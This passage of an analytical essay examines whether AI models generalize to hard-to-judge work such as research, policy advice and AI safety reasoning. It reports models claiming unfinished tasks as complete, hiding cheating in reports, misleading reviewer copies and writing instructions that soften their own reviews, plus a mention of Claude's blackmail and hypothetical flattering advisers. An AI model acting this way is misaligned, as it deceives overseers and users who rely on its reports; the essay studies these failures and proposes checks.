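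She saw some early signs of it. Before reasoning models existed, researchers had found that models trained on more computer code did better at reasoning problems in plain language. Reasoning models had also learned, mostly from math and code, to backtrack after a mistake and to split a problem into parts, which should help with a legal question or a travel plan. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, was more ambiguous evidence. It was good at something other than math and code, but OpenAI had trained it on browsing tasks made for the purpose, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of its skill had come from other training.

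The same ambiguity now affects almost every comparison between released models. Toner expected that rapid progress would require a favorable answer to at least one of her questions, and progress since then has been rapid. But developers can now grade far more kinds of work, using simulated office software and models that apply rubrics. When a new model writes a better report, it may have improved because training on code carried over to reports, or because developers trained it on reports directly.

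The evidence is mixed on whether skills carry over to tasks that training does not target. OpenAI's many mathematics papers without a computer-checked proof suggest that skill carries over within a subject, but the people Barber and Denain asked saw little transfer from math tasks to other work.

Honesty hasn't changed in a consistent direction. OpenAI's models became more capable with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but guessing fell with the first and rose with the second. That rise would be surprising if training in checkable skills reliably made models more candid. However, OpenAI changed many things between these models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the skills training.

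One of Kutasov's experiments gives a cleaner comparison, using several versions of a small Claude model. One version learned from a general set of examples, mainly math, coding and other harmless uses, with a little ordinary safety data. Another read documents about the constitution first, then learned from the same examples. The second version did better on every measure in a short form of the alignment audit and in tests of whether it understood and followed the constitution. The documents evidently added something that the general examples did not. But because both versions learned from those examples, the comparison can't show how the examples affected conduct, if at all.

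The same limit applies to the claim that training in skills did not cause Claude's blackmail. Part of the evidence is that good conduct persisted, and even improved, through the later round of reinforcement learning. But for that round, Kutasov and colleagues had picked tasks that target harmful behavior. A long run on coding problems alone might have had a different effect.

To answer Toner's question for conduct, researchers could train copies of one model on different amounts of math and code and nothing else. People who don't know which copy they are reading would then judge its essays and advice, and the researchers would measure how often each copy admits that it doesn't know something. There is good reason to expect the essays to improve more than the admissions. A model that has learned to find errors in a proof is probably better at finding the flaw in a user's business plan. But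 whether it tells the user about the flaw depends on what its training rewarded in similar conversations, and training on math problems doesn't include conversations where an answer could disappoint a user.

Toner's own guess was that computers would be able to grade only a small proportion of what people want from AI, but that models would generalize well enough to learn the rest from small, carefully chosen datasets of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each. Anthropic's three million tokens of ethical advice fit that guess quite well. On this view, spillover means that a neglected behavior can be trained with few examples, but somebody still has to notice the behavior and write them.

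Toner was unsure how broad each dataset could be. One set might cover everything a personal assistant does, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. Similarly, to reduce flattery, they might need only one set of examples about candor, or separate sets for relationships, business plans and spirituality. After Anthropic trained Claude on relationship advice, Claude also became less flattering on other subjects, which is weak evidence that such training transfers broadly across subjects.

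## The risk for capabilities whose quality is hard to judge

A small set of good examples can train a behavior only if someone can recognize a good example. Some of the work people most want from AI, such as research judgment, strategic advice and conceptual work on AI safety, is hard to judge because experts disagree about what is good or find out only years later. AI companies are unlikely to ignore all three, since better research judgment would help them build better models. The greater risk is that they train models on quick evaluations, which reward work for looking good.

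### Research judgment

Research judgment includes choosing a question worth studying, designing an experiment that could answer it, and recognizing which results matter. A program can check whether the experiment's code runs, but it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have gone.

Luck makes judging quality take even longer. Suppose one model picks projects that succeed 10% of the time and another's succeed 15% of the time. The second model is much more useful, but a lab would have to run about 680 projects from each to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference.

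A model with badly aligned research judgment would propose projects that impress a reviewer and present whatever results it got as a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so they couldn't return any answer in 22% of runs. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This may have been an honest mistake, but it would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions.

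Another researcher could catch that mistake by looking at the settings. Automated reviewers are less dependable. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting an automated reviewer alone to judge AI-written papers, and reports that a review that also covered the underlying artifacts found three kinds of failure. A poor choice of topic is harder to catch, because a pointless experiment can still be carried out without mistakes.

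### Strategic and policy advice

A government that asks an AI whether to subsidize chip factories can try only one answer. If it follows advice against subsidies and the industry shrinks, some people will blame the advice and others the world market. Even people who agree on what happened may disagree about whether the policy worked, because they weigh jobs, cost and security differently.

Scoring an adviser's forecasts helps a little. If a model predicted the results of five possible policies, a grader could later score its prediction for the one the government chose. The grader could not score the other four, although the advice depended on comparing all five.

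A badly aligned AI adviser might guess which policy a minister prefers and write a persuasive case for it. The minister would probably be the last to notice. Outside experts might see the problem, but ministers are used to their criticism and may discount it. A tester could ask the model the same question on behalf of two ministers with opposite views and compare the answers. This would catch flattery fairly easily, but it would miss advice that is equally bad for both.

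Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at strategy than at work that is easy to check. According to the *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR assessed what agents could do themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about the advice they would give.

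### Conceptual work on AI safety

Some safety research is easy to score, and agents based on Claude have beaten experienced researchers at reducing failures that have public benchmarks. Conceptual work deals with questions such as whether a method that keeps today's models honest would still work on models much more capable than the people checking them. Those models may not exist yet, so no experiment can settle the question directly. Experts often disagree, and checking an argument can take almost as long as writing it.

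A model that did this work badly might write fluent essays that rearrange familiar arguments. A more dangerous model would tend to conclude that its developer's next model is safe enough. A few specialists might notice these failures, but customers wouldn't, and a company in a hurry has little reason to seek a second opinion on a conclusion it welcomes.

Models are not yet good judges of such arguments either. When METR had them score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

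### The worry that models learn to seem useful

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in April 2026, argues that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check.

The observations come mostly from the author's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, particularly those whose completion was hard to see. When the author asked it to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, it often omitted substantial parts without mentioning it. On very difficult tasks, the models quite often cheated without making this clear in their reports. Opus 4.6 did less of this, but still did it.

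The author saw no obviously deliberate lies. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer worked on fairly simple cases. On harder ones, the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the first copy had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so a favorable review could be a poor sign of progress.

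These are one person's impressions, informed by conversations with other users, and they include no counts. The author often left agents running for long periods on very difficult tasks, and expects far fewer problems in ordinary software work with a person closely involved. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of ability. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps partly because it had learned to finish before a limit cut it off.

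The author suspects that Anthropic's graders couldn't fully check difficult tasks during training, so models earned rewards for incomplete work that looked complete and kept producing it in real use. On this account, the models have picked up bad habits and are not pursuing a hidden plan.

The square-root rule for dividing effort shows how strong that incentive could be. If real quality determines 90% of a grader's score and appearance the other 10%, a model that maximizes its score puts about 99% of its effort into quality. That share falls to half if quality determines half of the score, and to about 6% if quality determines 20%.

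The best support comes from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings made a model's wrong answers more convincing. This shows that the mechanism is real, but not that it caused what the author saw in Opus, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training. The claim about relative speed is also uncertain, because the author didn't measure how fast the models' work or its appearance improved.

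The author gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But similar problems, the author thought, would very likely persist on work that programs can't check and experts disagree about. Customers complain when an agent abandons a coding task, so companies have much more reason to fix that than to fix a weak argument about AI safety that few people will read closely.

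### What Epoch and METR found

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six newer models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

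Epoch graded six models by hand in November, and none met its employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

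That preference is a serious problem for anyone who wants models to grade research. If a model fails to rate a person's better analysis above its own, training on its ratings could reinforce the weaknesses the training is supposed to remove.

Still, this is a small set of tasks from one organization, and its staff decide what counts as good. The finding that no model passed any task also partly reflects which tasks were kept. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If evaluators drop the tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always look difficult.

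METR's results give more reason for optimism about progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

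They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge them. Newsroom America reports that a year earlier the models' designs were "clearly below the bar," while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar." Yet METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard an evaluation must meet for a researcher to want to use it. Descriptions like these make it hard to say how fast the models are improving.

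### Why measurement is getting harder

Even tasks with definite answers are becoming expensive to use as tests. Evaluators usually time each task by paying skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing 50 new 32-hour tasks. With two people per task, the work would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, equally demanding tasks a year later would be about ten times as long and take 32,000 hours to time.

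The resulting figures are also less exact than they look. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

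Graders of hard-to-judge work face both problems, and they also have to agree on what good work is. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Progress that a verdict of failure hides

Some AI safety researchers reply that people underestimate models on hard-to-judge tasks because they ask only whether the result is good enough to use. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will almost never meet all 20. At 82%, it succeeds in about 2% of attempts, which still looks like failure. At 97%, it succeeds in 54%. Someone who counts only complete successes would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden leap.

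One researcher looked for this pattern by asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety by debate. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, two players debate which digit an image shows by revealing pixels one at a time. One player defends the true answer and the other a false one. A small neural network that sees only six pixels picks the winner. The models had to train this judge and program the players, which choose moves by searching through possible continuations of the game.

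The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met. Judged as a whole, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, while most attempts by GPT-5 and later models succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

The researcher also concludes that a task can look impossible to grade just because every attempt is terrible. The 2023 attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have found little difference between them. Once models produced partly working programs, the same 14 requirements distinguished better attempts from worse ones.

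This is a good reason not to treat today's failures in research judgment as permanent, but it is much weaker evidence that graders will soon be able to judge such work. The task had a published answer, so someone who knew it could write down the requirements. Nobody can write 14 requirements for a promising research direction before the research happens. The task is also mostly programming, although a model needs a conceptual understanding of what the debate is supposed to show. With only 36 attempts at one experiment, the study can't show how common the pattern is.

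Some details even support Redwood's worry. GPT-4 Turbo was the first of the models to use placeholder functions, which stand in for unwritten code, extensively to avoid the hardest parts. Later, GPT-4.1 and o3 produced programs that looked mostly correct, but some left out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the liar help its opponent. The faults became harder to spot as the attempts improved. Although a careful check can still catch a wrong sign in a program, an essay with one bad premise may persuade everyone who reads it.

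### Whether the gap is closing

Models are getting better at work that is hard to judge. In February, an Epoch researcher found that AI failed every task he tried to delegate to it. By October, the best models met about two-thirds of the criteria on a broader set of tasks, and in November Fable 5.2 met 82%. The three sets of tests aren't strictly comparable, and OpenAI's score didn't rise between October and November, but the overall trend fits METR's findings.

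Hard-to-judge work is less likely to be catching up with checkable work, which has also improved very quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. But ease of grading can't account for the whole difference, because real work differs from benchmarks in many ways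 besides being harder to check. For example, an employee's request may depend on old conversations or an unfamiliar codebase.

None of these figures directly tests Redwood's claim, which compares how good work looks with how good it is. To test it, a developer could have experts rate the same work twice, first after a quick reading and again after several days of checking. If the drop from the first rating to the second grew with each generation of models, the claim would be right. Epoch's hand-grading is closer to the second rating, but there are no quick ratings of the same work to compare it with.

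### Relying on work before anyone can judge it

Developers can use AI for research before this question is answered, and they already do. Full automation still seems some way off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new test. But a company can depend heavily on AI for particular decisions long before AI can do the entire job.

A better model can make this riskier if its mistakes are harder to find. Suppose a developer orders 100 safety analyses from each of two models, and a reviewer, like the grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey, catches 68% of the weaker model's mistakes but only 17% of the stronger model's. If the weaker model gets 30 analyses wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong, the reviewer misses about 10 of the weaker model's wrong analyses and about 17 of the stronger model's. The stronger model would have to get fewer than 12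 wrong for the developer to be better off. Real reviewers may do much better than this, but fewer mistakes aren't enough to show that relying on the work has become safer.

Redwood's author thinks the problem will eventually damage safety research more than other AI research. An AI company soon finds out if a change to training doesn't improve its models, but a mistaken argument that a powerful model will stay under control might go untested until the model is in use. The author also expects developers to hand nearly all safety work to AI once models are capable enough. Models would then have to be reliable on the questions where people are worst at checking their work.

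Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much AI is speeding up AI R&D. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to evidence on this question for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

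Some precautions take little effort. Redwood's experience suggests asking a model directly whether it completed every instruction, and telling reviewers what kinds of cheating to look for. A developer can also have people write the instructions for AI reviewers, because models sometimes gave their own reviewers instructions that produced gentler reviews.

For important work, a developer could check a random sample far more thoroughly than the rest. In the example with the stronger model, the reviewer accepts about 97 analyses, of which 17 are wrong. If experts carefully checked ten of those 97, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong analysis, and the developer would then have reason to rely less on the others. This works for an experiment that someone can rerun. But if experts still disagree about a conceptual argument after a week with it, the developer can't get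 an error rate from the sample and has to decide how much to trust the work without one.
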